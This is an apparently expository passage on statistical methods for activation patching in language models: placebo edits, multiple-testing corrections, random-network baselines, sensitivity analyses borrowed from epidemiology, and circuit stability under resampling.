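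| Log word frequency | SMD | 0.42 | 0.08 | Average gap 0.2, largest 0.6 |
| Token count × log word frequency | SMD | 0.37 | 0.07 | – |
| Topic | Cramér's V | 0.20 | 0 | Same in all pairs |
| All words | Classifier AUROC | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
| All words except sentiment words | Classifier AUROC | 0.81 | 0.54 | – |

The classifier still scores 0.98 with all the words because it can use the sentiment words, which belong to the target variable. Without them its score falls to 0.54, which would be within the range expected by chance if shuffled labels gave 0.50 ± 0.04. The largest remaining concern is word frequency, which still differs by a factor of about four in some pairs (0.6 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). The researcher could check whether the patching effects change without those pairs.

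## Would a harmless edit have picked out the same components?

A dataset can pass every balance check and still give misleading patching effects, because a component may respond to a difference nobody measured or to almost any change in the prompt. One way to check is with a placebo edit, which changes the wording but not the correct answer or the target variable. If a head has the same patching effect when "store" becomes "market" as when the giver changes from John to Mary, we can't attribute its effect to the change of giver.

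Epidemiologists use negative controls for the same purpose. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) mentions an example from air pollution research. Pollution can't cause deaths on the day before it occurs, so if a study finds a link between the two, something else must explain it, perhaps the season.

Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, write that a valid negative control must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome under study and must share the sources of bias that worry the researcher. In a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, only 4.3% explained why they assumed that the biases were shared.

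### Gender swaps and paraphrases

Yang and colleagues used placebo edits to re-examine studies of bias in language models. They used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice medical benchmark, after removing questions in which the patient's gender was clinically relevant. When they swapped all the gendered words, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions. When they instead paraphrased one sentence without changing the gender, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference was not significant (p = 0.272), so the changes after the gender swap may not reflect gender bias.

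A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. This 1.4-point difference was significant (p = 0.038), so gender had an effect beyond rewording, but it was much smaller than 7.4%.

The comparison is fair only if both edits are about the same size. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B changed 6% of its answers to one question when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they altered 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2 write paraphrases that changed the same share of tokens as the edit under study. In one 58-token patient message, the gender swap changed one token, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly".

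They then used MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient cases from which earlier researchers had concluded that models are sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. They tested four edits: swapping the gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding colourful language. They compared each edit with matched paraphrases on three yes/no questions about care, using two models and five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests. Only 5 were significant after correction for multiple testing, and all 5 involved colourful language and the smaller model.

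A badly matched placebo edit would have made the effect of colourful language look larger. When the question was whether a patient could manage at home, colourful language changed the larger model's answers 10 percentage points more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but only 2 points more often than a matched paraphrase did. Repeated sampling of the same prompt was also an inadequate control. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated sampling did, but 12 of those 14 showed no more change than the paraphrases did.

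With only 100 cases, these tests could have missed modest effects. Matching also worked poorly for the largest edits. When an edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the intended share. The rest all changed too few tokens. That mismatch makes the edit under study look stronger by comparison, so it can't explain the lack of significant results.

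The method can detect real effects. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the smaller model changed 87% of its answers, 84 percentage points more than after a paraphrase. Raising the patient's age by one year, which shouldn't affect that question, made no significant difference on four of the five measures and a borderline one on the fifth (p = 0.046).

They also found gender bias in a task where one would expect it. Qwen3-32B classified the subjects of 4,472 biographies as professors or nurses. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. This rarely changed the answer, since the log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 between biographies. The answer flipped only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase.

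Flip rates can therefore miss a real effect. Yang and colleagues recommend measures such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the model's output probabilities before and after the edit for each prompt. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the divergence reflects the change even though the answer is still yes. With a smaller model and 1,724 biographies, the flip rate no longer showed a significant gender effect (p = 0.093), while the divergence still did (p = 0.00002). The divergence also did better than the flip rate in simulations with known effects.

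All of this concerns outputs. Yang and colleagues didn't patch any components, and their results don't show that any published circuit is wrong.

### Adapting the comparison to patching

A circuit researcher could make the same comparison for each component. The following procedure is a proposal:

1. Write a clean prompt, such as "When Mary and John went to the store on Lincoln Street, John gave a drink to".
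2. Make the target edit by changing the second "John" to "Mary". The correct answer changes from Mary to John.
3. Make a placebo edit of the same size to the clean prompt by changing "Lincoln" to "Franklin". The correct answer is still Mary.
4. Patch each component into the clean run twice, once from each edited prompt.
5. Subtract the placebo effect from the target effect for each prompt, and test whether the average difference is zero.
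6. Correct for the number of components.

For prompt $i$ and component $j$, the difference in step 5 is

$$d_{ij} = S_{ij}^{\text{target}} - S_{ij}^{\text{placebo}}$$

where $S$ is the patching effect. Suppose that over 200 prompts a head has an average effect of −0.50 under the target edit and −0.42 under the placebo, and that the differences have a standard deviation of 0.80. The average difference is −0.08 and its standard error is 0.80/√200 = 0.057, so t = −1.4, which is not significant. A second head with the same target effect but a placebo effect of −0.10 would have t = −7.1.

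The test compares the two edits and doesn't require the placebo effect to be zero. Hunter and colleagues make a similar point about medical placebos, which researchers often expect to have some effect. Drinking any fluid can raise blood pressure a little, so decaffeinated coffee is a better comparison for ordinary coffee than drinking nothing.

Changing a street name is a closer comparison than changing "store" to "market", because it replaces one proper name with another, as the main edit does. The two edits should also be close together in the prompt, because in GPT-style models an edit can't affect activations at earlier tokens. Even then, two single-token edits can disturb a component by different amounts, so it would be worth reporting how far each one moves the component's activation on average.

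### A placebo for each suspected confound

The second condition that Bots and colleagues describe matters just as much here. In the invented example from earlier, head A favours the name that occurs once, and head B favours whichever name comes first. If the researcher's target edit swaps the names throughout, it changes the word order as well as the giver.

| Edit to "Mary and John … John gave" | Type | Effect of A | Effect of B |
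|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the names throughout | Target | −4 | −2 |
| Change the street name | Placebo | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse the names in the first clause | Placebo | 0 | −2 |

Both heads appear specific to the target edit when the placebo changes the street name. Only the placebo that reverses the names shows that head B's effect comes from word order. A placebo edit can therefore reveal a confound only if it changes the feature responsible.

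Reversing the names is a valid placebo only if word order isn't part of the mechanism under study. The S-inhibition heads also respond to this edit, so a researcher who wants to include their position signal in the circuit shouldn't subtract the edit's effect.

### Measuring an edit that doesn't change the answer

Some common output measures don't work for a placebo edit. For example, the difference between the logits of the clean prompt's answer and the corrupted prompt's answer is always zero, because both answers are "Mary".

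A patch can also be measured by the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that it accounts for. Suppose the logit difference between Mary and John is 3.5 on the clean prompt and 3.4 after the placebo edit. A patch that moves it by only 0.05 then accounts for half the gap. If the edit leaves the logit difference at exactly 3.5, the gap is zero and the share is undefined.

The simplest solution is to use Mary's logit minus John's for both edits, and to report the change in logits without dividing by the gap. The researcher could add the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the patched and clean outputs as a second measure. It detects changes that the logit difference misses, but some of these may be unrelated to the task. For example, changing the street might make "the" a more likely next word without affecting the choice between the two names.

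### Correcting for the number of components

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using standard analyses of the time, they found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. These analyses tested a very large number of small brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some regions appeared significant by chance.

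Patching also produces false positives when many components are tested. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If none of them responded differently to the target and placebo edits, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce about seven false positives. Testing all 32,491 edges would produce about 1,600.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/144 = 0.00035 for the heads. In the example with 200 prompts, a head would need a t-statistic of about 3.6 in either direction. The correction makes even one false positive unlikely, but it can be too strict when many components have similar scores.

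Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied how models continue patterns of arbitrary words, such as ABA, and used a correction based on random sign changes to determine which heads had a significant patching effect. The procedure gives each pair's scores a random sign, averages them for each head and records the largest average. It repeats this 5,000 times and sets the threshold at the value that the largest average exceeds in only 5% of repetitions. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test.

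This method suits the placebo comparison because, if the two edits have interchangeable effects, $d_{ij}$ is as likely to be positive as negative, so the researcher can flip its sign at random. Flipping the signs for all of a prompt's components together preserves the correlations between them. Dividing each average by its standard error prevents a few noisy components from setting the threshold for all the others.

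When testing thousands of edges, researchers may accept some false positives to find more real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false positives among the selected components. With a 5% limit, a list of 40 edges would contain about two false positives on average. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) applies this correction in tests of what attention heads do.

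### Random activations and random heads

Several patching studies already use controls that don't involve a second edit. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) adjusts patching effects for the effect of a random change to the activation of the same size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tests whether patching can make a model switch to a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching caused the switch up to 96% of the time, although this figure comes from a single prompt. The controls, which replaced the activation with zeros or with one from another donor prompt, almost never caused it.

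These controls rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have produced the result. They don't show which part of the edit mattered, because a random vector doesn't contain the nuisance features of the corrupted prompt.

Wessel copied activations from a prompt with ten examples of the ABA pattern into one with no examples, which raised Gemma 2-2B's accuracy from 1% to 56%. One control copied activations from the same number of random heads and left accuracy below 1%. A second control took activations from a prompt with the same pattern but different words. Wessel writes that the main effect must be larger than the effect of either control before one can attribute it to the circuit.

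In Llama-3.1-8B, however, one group of heads raised accuracy on one-example prompts to 83% whether the words matched or differed. Wessel reasonably takes this as evidence that the heads represent the abstract pattern. But under that interpretation, the second control can't also serve as a baseline that the main effect has to exceed. Stating in advance what would count as a null result, as Bots and colleagues recommend, would avoid this ambiguity.

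### Comparing with a random network

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that correcting for multiple tests isn't enough. Researchers have obtained plausible explanations even from neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues attribute this mainly to non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations can fit the same data. For instance, two circuits may each be sufficient for a behaviour, and a faithfulness score can't show which one is "the" mechanism.

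As a minimum check, they propose running the same method on many randomized copies of the network. If $T$ measures how good an explanation looks, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T \geq T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the result for the trained network and $B$ is the number of random ones.

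One experiment made this comparison with probes rather than circuits. Probes trained on every layer of BERT, an older language model, detected the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 20 randomized versions of the model. Probes for parts of speech did do significantly better in the middle layers, though by much less than the comparison with guessing had suggested. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so even a layer that beat all 20 couldn't remain significant after a correction for testing several layers.

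Applying the test to circuits would need care. A random network scores Mary and John almost equally, so the denominator of the usual faithfulness formula would be close to zero. More importantly, the test can't replace a placebo edit. A trained model may respond strongly to a rare name when a random one does not, so a component that responds only to rarity would pass. Méloux and colleagues themselves describe ruling out such artifacts as a very low bar.

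### Earlier tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had already applied formal tests to six circuits. Two came from small models that researchers had built to contain a known circuit, and researchers had found the other four in trained transformers. Shi and colleagues defined three strict tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher.
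- Independence: once the circuit is knocked out, the scores of what remains have no relation to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: the circuit has no unnecessary edges.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
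| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The minimality test compares the circuit's edges with irrelevant ones. Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of its new edges and measured how much the score changed. They repeated this up to 10,000 times to estimate how much removing an irrelevant edge typically changes the score. They then looked for edges in the original circuit whose removal changed the score no more than that, using a Bonferroni correction. They could remove about 20% of the indirect object circuit's edges and 50% of the greater-than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

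The indirect object and greater-than circuits did better in an easier test, where they were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. They are clearly not random collections of components. But Shi and colleagues used the original tasks and prompt pairs in all these tests, so the tests can't replace a placebo edit.

### Is any paraphrase neutral?

A placebo edit, though meant to be harmless, probably still changes the prompt's meaning a little. Even "somewhat" and "fairly" differ slightly in meaning, and Yang and colleagues accept that no rewording of a medical case is certain to preserve its meaning. If a placebo edit changes the meaning, the target edit's effect has to exceed the effect of that change as well as general sensitivity to wording. This makes the test too strict, so it may miss components that do respond to the target variable.

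Bots and colleagues point out that a negative control can also mislead in the opposite direction: it may show no effect because the study is too small or because two biases cancel out. In *Negative controls*, Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) add that bias in a negative control doesn't necessarily mean that the main comparison is biased, or the reverse. For instance, "Franklin" might have an unusual association with "Mary" unrelated to how the model handles the giver.

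Several placebo edits are better than one, because an odd association is unlikely to affect all of them. For example, researchers could change the street, the drink and the shop in turn. Averaging the results could hide a strong response to one edit, so it is better to report each result separately. Bots and colleagues mention that researchers could rank controls in advance by how well they meet the assumptions, so that they can't decide which controls to trust after seeing the results.

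### Components with two roles

A component can process the target variable and also respond to changes in general. Early layers are likely to contain many such components, since all later layers depend on them. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) gives an example with ablation instead of patching. Researchers selected five heads for their effect on a copying task, four of them in the first two layers. Removing these heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats (a unit of log-probability) on that task, compared with 0.029 for random heads. But after subtracting the effect on an arithmetic task, only 0.139 nats remained, which was within the range for random heads (−0.130 to 0.163).

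The heads matter for copying, but the experiment doesn't show that they are specific to it. A component that fails the placebo comparison may also be necessary for the behaviour, so the researcher shouldn't automatically remove it from the circuit. It is more accurate to label it non-specific and report both effects.

As with counterbalanced pairs, the researcher should keep the signs of the effects when averaging them. Suppose any edit changes a head's contribution by 0.4, up on half the prompts and down on the other half, and the target edit also lowers it by 0.3 every time. The placebo effects are then +0.4 and −0.4, and the target effects are +0.1 and −0.7. If the researcher drops the signs, both sets average 0.4, and the head seems to respond no more to the target edit than to the placebo. With the signs kept, the averages are 0 and −0.3, and the difference is the target edit's own effect.

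## How strong would an unmatched difference have to be to explain the result?

Matching covers only the features on the researcher's list, and a placebo edit tests only the features it changes. Another difference between the prompts could still be producing the patching effects. A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong that difference would have to be to overturn the conclusion. The researcher then judges whether a difference that strong is plausible.

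Having many unlisted features is less dangerous than it seems. Stuart points out that matching on measured features also balances unmeasured ones to the extent that the two are correlated. For example, names of equal frequency are probably also shared by similar numbers of famous people.

### Rosenbaum's bound for matched pairs

The classic method, which Paul Rosenbaum introduced in 1987, applies to pairs in which one person received a treatment and the other did not. *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (Hasegawa and Small, 2017) explains it for yes/no outcomes. Among the pairs in which exactly one person recovered, a pair is favourable if that person had the treatment. If the treatment does nothing, the same person would have recovered anyway, so whether the pair is favourable depends only on who was treated. In a randomized trial, the chance of a favourable pair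 is then one half.

Now suppose a hidden feature, such as wealth, affects who gets treated. Let $\omega_1$ be the odds of treatment for the person who recovers and $\omega_2$ the odds for the other. Given that exactly one of them was treated, the chance that it was the first is

$$p = \frac{\omega_1}{\omega_1 + \omega_2} = \frac{\omega_1/\omega_2}{1 + \omega_1/\omega_2}$$

If the hidden feature can make the odds differ by at most a factor of Γ (gamma), then $p$ is at most Γ/(1 + Γ). The chance of getting $k$ or more favourable pairs out of $n$ is therefore no higher than it would be for $n$ tosses of a coin with that bias:

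$$P(T \geq k) \leq \sum_{t=k}^{n} \binom{n}{t} \left(\frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}\right)^{t} \left(\frac{1}{1+\Gamma}\right)^{n-t}$$

For 80 favourable pairs out of 100, this gives:

| Γ | Highest chance of a favourable pair | Highest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | Below 0.000000001 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.002 |
| 2.61 | 0.723 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.15 |

The result stays significant unless a hidden feature can change the odds by a factor (Γ) of more than about 2.6. For heavy smoking and lung cancer, that factor is about 6. *Complex Discontinuity Designs Using Covariates* (2020) reports that repeating a school grade made Chilean pupils less likely to repeat a later one. That finding loses significance just above Γ = 1.34.

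Collecting more pairs raises the threshold, but if 80% of pairs are favourable it can never exceed 4, because at Γ = 4 a hidden feature alone could produce that percentage. With 800 favourable pairs out of 1,000, the threshold rises to about 3.5. Rosenbaum calls the amount of hidden bias that a design can withstand in large samples its design sensitivity, and uses it to compare designs.

The bound assumes the worst case for how the hidden feature relates to the outcome. *Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies* (2026) notes that Γ limits the feature's influence on treatment but doesn't model its link to the outcome. To reach the bound, the feature would have to predict almost perfectly who recovers.

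Γ = 1 may also be too optimistic a starting point. If the measured features are still unbalanced after matching, Heng and colleagues recommend starting from the smallest Γ compatible with that imbalance.

### E-values and partial R²

Two newer measures take account of the confounder's links to both treatment and outcome. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced the E-value for risk ratios. If the treated group's risk is RR times the other group's, then

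$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR \times (RR - 1)}$$

In one study, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of a respiratory infection as babies who were only breastfed. The E-value is 7.3, which means that a confounder such as smoking would need a risk ratio of 7.3 with both feeding and death to explain the whole difference, or a weaker link to one and a stronger link to the other. The lower end of the confidence interval was 1.8, for which the E-value is 3.0.

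A small p-value doesn't guarantee a large E-value, because a large sample can establish that an association exists even when it is weak and easy to explain away. Breastfeeding had a risk ratio of 0.80 for childhood leukaemia, with p < 0.001, but the E-value is only 1.8. (The E-value for a ratio below 1 is calculated from its inverse.)

A confounder as strong as the E-value would not necessarily explain the result. A rare one, for example, would cause less bias. *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* adds that the bounds behind the method are not always sharp, so the true maximum bias can be smaller than the formula allows.

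Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, developed a version for regression. It uses the partial R², the share of the remaining variation that a variable explains once the measured features are accounted for. Their robustness value is the partial R² that a confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to reduce the estimated effect to zero:

$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right), \qquad f = \frac{|t|}{\sqrt{df}}$$

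Here $t$ is the t-statistic for the treatment and $df$ is the degrees of freedom. If t = 4 and df = 100, then f = 0.4 and the robustness value is 0.33. A confounder that explained less than 33% of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome couldn't account for the whole effect. If it explained all the remaining variation in the outcome, it would need to explain only 14% of the remaining variation in the treatment.

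According to *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026), the robustness value and the E-value express the same general idea, the minimum strength a confounder would need to explain the result. Neither shows whether a confounder of that strength exists. To judge this, researchers commonly compare the hypothetical confounder with features they did measure, as *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes.

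*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) applies these methods to text. It estimates the effect of one attribute of a text while controlling for the rest, which a language model summarizes as a vector. The vector inevitably leaves out some information, and a robustness value indicates how much omitted information the estimate could tolerate. The paper studies the effects of texts and does not examine the components of a model that reads them.

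### What could Γ mean for prompts?

Researchers don't assign prompts to the clean or corrupted side at random, so the odds of treatment have no direct counterpart in a patching study. One could instead use Γ to describe how unevenly a nuisance feature is distributed across pairs, though this is only a proposal.

A pair is favourable if patching from the target edit lowers the logit difference more than patching from a placebo edit does. Suppose the target variable has no effect on a component, and name rarity alone determines which pairs are favourable. If the researcher draws the names at random, and rarity makes a pair favourable at most Γ times as often as unfavourable, the same formula applies. With 80 favourable pairs out of 100, the result would lose significance only if rarity made a pair favourable in more than 72% of draws.

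Researchers can measure how unevenly a named feature is split between the two prompts across pairs. If the corrupted prompt has the rarer name in 55 pairs and the more common name in 45, the ratio is only 1.2. But inserting "not" makes the corrupted prompt longer in every pair. No finite Γ describes this imbalance, so no number of favourable pairs could rule out length as the explanation.

Hasegawa and Small faced a similar problem in a study of 699 drivers who had been in collisions. Earlier researchers had compared each driver's phone use in the ten minutes before the crash with their use at the same time on another day. Some drivers may not have been driving at that time on the other day, and may have used a landline whenever they were not driving. Such a driver could appear in the comparison only as someone who was on a cellphone just before the crash, which makes Γ infinite for that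 pair. Hasegawa and Small prove that for yes/no outcomes, Γ can describe the average bias over all pairs instead of the worst case.

The same averaging would help with prompts. If a feature is completely lopsided in 20 of 100 pairs and balanced in the rest, the average chance of a favourable pair is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. This corresponds to a Γ of 1.5, and the result still holds at that value. If the feature is lopsided in half the pairs, the average chance is 0.75 and Γ is 3, which is too large for the result to hold.

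The calculation treats pairs as independent, but 100 pairs from five templates may behave more like five observations. It also leaves out the size of the effects, which matters in patching.

### Nuisance effect times imbalance

A simpler calculation uses the effects themselves. Cinelli and Hazlett summarize the bias from an omitted feature as its "impact times its imbalance". For a patching study, one can write

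$$S_{\text{observed}} = S_{\text{target}} + \gamma \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the average difference in the nuisance feature between the two sides, and $\gamma$ is the patching effect of changing that feature by one unit. To explain the whole result, the nuisance effect must reach $S_{\text{observed}} / \delta$.

Suppose a researcher replaces positive words in reviews with negative ones, and copying one head's activation from the negative reviews lowers the logit difference by 1.2. The negative words are also rarer, by 0.4 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 2.5. If rarity explained the whole effect, making the words ten times rarer would have to lower the logit difference by 1.2 / 0.4 = 3.0. Better matching raises this threshold. If the words differed in rarity by only 0.2 and the effect were still 1.2, the threshold would be 6.0.

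In medicine and social science, the analysis usually stops there. Cinelli and Hazlett use a study of Darfur in which people injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 index of support for peace. The injured may have been more likely to live in the village centre. If they were 25 percentage points more likely to live there, living in the centre would have to raise the score by about 0.4 to explain the result. Cinelli and Hazlett can argue that such a large effect is implausible because the centres and outskirts were much alike, but nobody can test it by moving the villagers.

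A circuit researcher can often run the missing experiment, which in the review example means writing pairs that replace a positive word with an equally positive one that is ten times rarer. Suppose copying the head's activation from these prompts lowers the logit difference by 0.5. Rarity then accounts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the original effect and leaves 1.0 for sentiment. If the confidence interval for rarity's effect extends to 0.8, rarity could account for up to 0.32, which still leaves 0.88 for sentiment. A paper could report that rarity would need an effect of 3.0 to explain the result and that its measured effect was 0.5.

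The direction matters too. If the rarer positive words raised the logit difference by 0.5 instead, rarity would be offsetting part of the effect of sentiment, which would be 1.4.

The researcher can't measure the effect of a feature nobody has thought of, and can only compare the threshold with the effects of features already measured. The features must be on a common scale, because halving the unit of measurement halves a feature's effect per unit and doubles its imbalance. Suppose the strongest of ten measured features changes the logit difference by 0.8 per standard deviation. With an imbalance of 0.4 standard deviations, an unknown feature would need an effect of 3.0, almost four times as strong. Cinelli and Hazlett warn that such comparisons can mislead in observational studies because the hidden confounder also distorts the estimates for the measured features. Pairs that change one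 feature at a time largely avoid this problem, although the unknown feature could still be stronger than all ten.

### When two features interact

The calculation assumes that the effects of the target and nuisance features add up. Suppose a head responds weakly to negative words and to rare words, but strongly to words that are both:

| Change from the clean prompt | Drop in the logit difference |
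|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Rarer word, still positive | 0.2 |
| Negative word, equally common | 0.3 |
| Rarer negative word | 1.2 |

Subtracting the effect of rarity from the combined effect gives 1.0, the effect of changing sentiment in rare words. In common words, the effect is only 0.3. The interaction is 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.7, and a researcher needs the third row of the table to detect it. Crossing the two features, as in a factorial design, provides all four rows.

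Components can interact as well. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether a head's patching effect stays the same after an earlier head changes. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the logit difference when the earlier head's output is $u$ and the later head's is $v$, with 0 for their clean outputs. The interaction is

$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

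Suppose the clean score is 3.5, replacing only the later head's output gives 2.5, and replacing the earlier head's output while holding the later one at its clean value gives 3.0. If the effects are additive, replacing both gives 2.0. If replacing both gave 2.4 instead, the interaction would be 0.4.

Ordinary patching of one head at a time generally supplies neither of the first two terms. When a researcher patches the earlier head, the later one recomputes its output, so the experiment never holds it at its clean value. Kadu and colleagues prove that some interactions can therefore be invisible. If the later head's output is a linear function of the earlier head's, and the logit difference is a polynomial of degree three or less in the two outputs, then patching one head at a time leaves 30% of the dimensions of possible explanations undetectable. With five heads, the figure is 71.4%. No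 such interaction was completely invisible in their 185 runs on three real models, but in 171 of those runs the predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible (in mean square) when they patched both places at once.

For the indirect object circuit, the interaction was small. The study paired four S-inhibition heads with three name movers in GPT-2 small and measured all four terms. In the median run, the root-mean-square interaction was 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect, although the largest single value in a run was typically 17.4%. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small interaction. The comparison with heads outside the circuit was inconclusive because most of their interactions were too close to numerical noise.

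This supports adding up the effects of those heads' outputs. It doesn't test how S-inhibition heads change the name movers' outputs, since Kadu and colleagues held those outputs fixed. It also doesn't show that a nuisance feature and the target variable have additive effects within one head. Showing that requires crossed prompts.

A cubic model fitted to ordinary patching data predicted the interaction with a typical error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero every time. Running the extra experiments is therefore much safer than extrapolating.

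### Backup components

When researchers remove the name movers from the indirect object circuit, backup heads take over much of the copying. *Copy Suppression* (2023) adds that negative heads also compensate by attending less to the correct name, so they lower its logit less. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds incomplete compensation for many heads in later layers.

Such compensation can make both the target effect and the nuisance effect look too small. It may also distort the comparison between them, depending on its form. Suppose later components cancel 40% of any change. They reduce a head's observed effect from 2.0 to 1.2 and its nuisance effect from 1.0 to 0.6 per unit. With an imbalance of 0.4, the nuisance feature accounts for 20% of the observed effect with or without compensation. If compensation instead begins only after a large change, it could shrink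 the target effect but not the nuisance effect, which would exaggerate the role of the nuisance feature.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) provide evidence for the proportional form in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They studied true/false judgments in four models, where one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect. They gradually moved these neurons' activations from their clean values to their values on the paired prompt, and measured how the contributions of later parts of the model changed. Of 81 later parts, 68 responded reliably. Most of these opposed the main neurons even in the unaltered model, and their opposition weakened as the main signal did. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three points predicted fairly well the responses at points in between, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In the indirect object circuit,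 seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern.

If most compensation works this way, it distorts the additive calculation less than one might expect. However, the linear relationships hold only between the clean and corrupted values, and responses level off beyond that range. A compensating component may also oppose a head's signal about sentiment but not its signal about rarity, so the two effects may not shrink by the same proportion.

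### What patching makes unnecessary

Zhang and Nanda describe activation patching as a variant of causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. In social science, this usually also requires a sensitivity analysis. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, explain why with an experiment on 136 students. Each student watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally, one presenting it as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The second report made students less tolerant of the Klan's speeches, and the researchers wanted to know whether it did so by making public order seem more important.

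The researchers could randomize the report but not the students' attitudes. A student's political ideology might affect both concern for public order and tolerance of the Klan, so a correlation between the two wouldn't show that one caused the other. Imai and colleagues therefore need two assumptions, together called sequential ignorability. The first is that nothing hidden influences both the treatment and the later variables, and randomization ensures this. The second is that, among people with the same treatment and background, nothing hidden influences both the mediator (concern for public order) and the outcome (tolerance). Even a randomized experiment can't test the second assumption directly, so they propose a sensitivity analysis for it. *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) presents one based on partial R².

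Patching removes the need for the second assumption because the researcher sets the mediator directly. For a person under treatment $t$, Imai and colleagues define the mediation effect as

$$\delta(t) = Y(t, M(1)) - Y(t, M(0))$$

where $M(1)$ and $M(0)$ are the mediator's values with and without the treatment. One of the two outcomes is always unobservable, since nobody can watch one report while holding the attitude that the other would have produced. With patching, the researcher can compute both.

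The sensitivity analysis can then concentrate on the edit, which may still change rarity along with sentiment.

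## Does the circuit survive new samples and new wordings?

Repeating a circuit search rarely produces exactly the same circuit. If the new prompts come from the same templates, the difference is sampling error. If the templates are new, the wording may be responsible. If the prompts are the same and only the scoring rule or cut-off has changed, the difference comes from the method. These are worth varying separately, because a researcher who changes them all at once can't tell which one mattered.

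### Measuring the overlap

The bootstrap estimates sampling error without new data. The researcher draws 1,000 pairs at random from a dataset of 1,000, putting each pair back before drawing the next. Some pairs then appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all. Repeating this 100 times gives 100 slightly different datasets, and the researcher searches for a circuit using each one.

The Jaccard index measures how similar two of these circuits are. It divides the number of edges they share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

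$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Two circuits of 100 edges that share 80 have an index of 80/120 = 0.67. To reach 0.8, they would have to share 89. Larger circuits also overlap more by chance. Two random selections of 30% of a model's edges have an index of about 0.18, while two random selections of 1% have an index of only 0.005.

If the 1,000 pairs come from five templates, practically every bootstrap sample will contain all five, so the bootstrap can't show whether the circuit would change with a sixth. Resampling whole templates would be a better test, but it needs many more than five templates.

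### From unstable scores to unstable circuits

Méloux and colleagues first measured how much a single edge's effect varies across individual prompts from the indirect object and greater-than tasks in GPT-2 small. When they patched edges exactly, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

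The average can be reliable despite this variation. Over 1,000 pairs, a standard deviation of 0.05 gives a standard error of 0.05/√1000 ≈ 0.0016. The circuit can still change, because the search keeps or drops each edge by comparing its score with a cut-off, and a tiny change can move a score across it.

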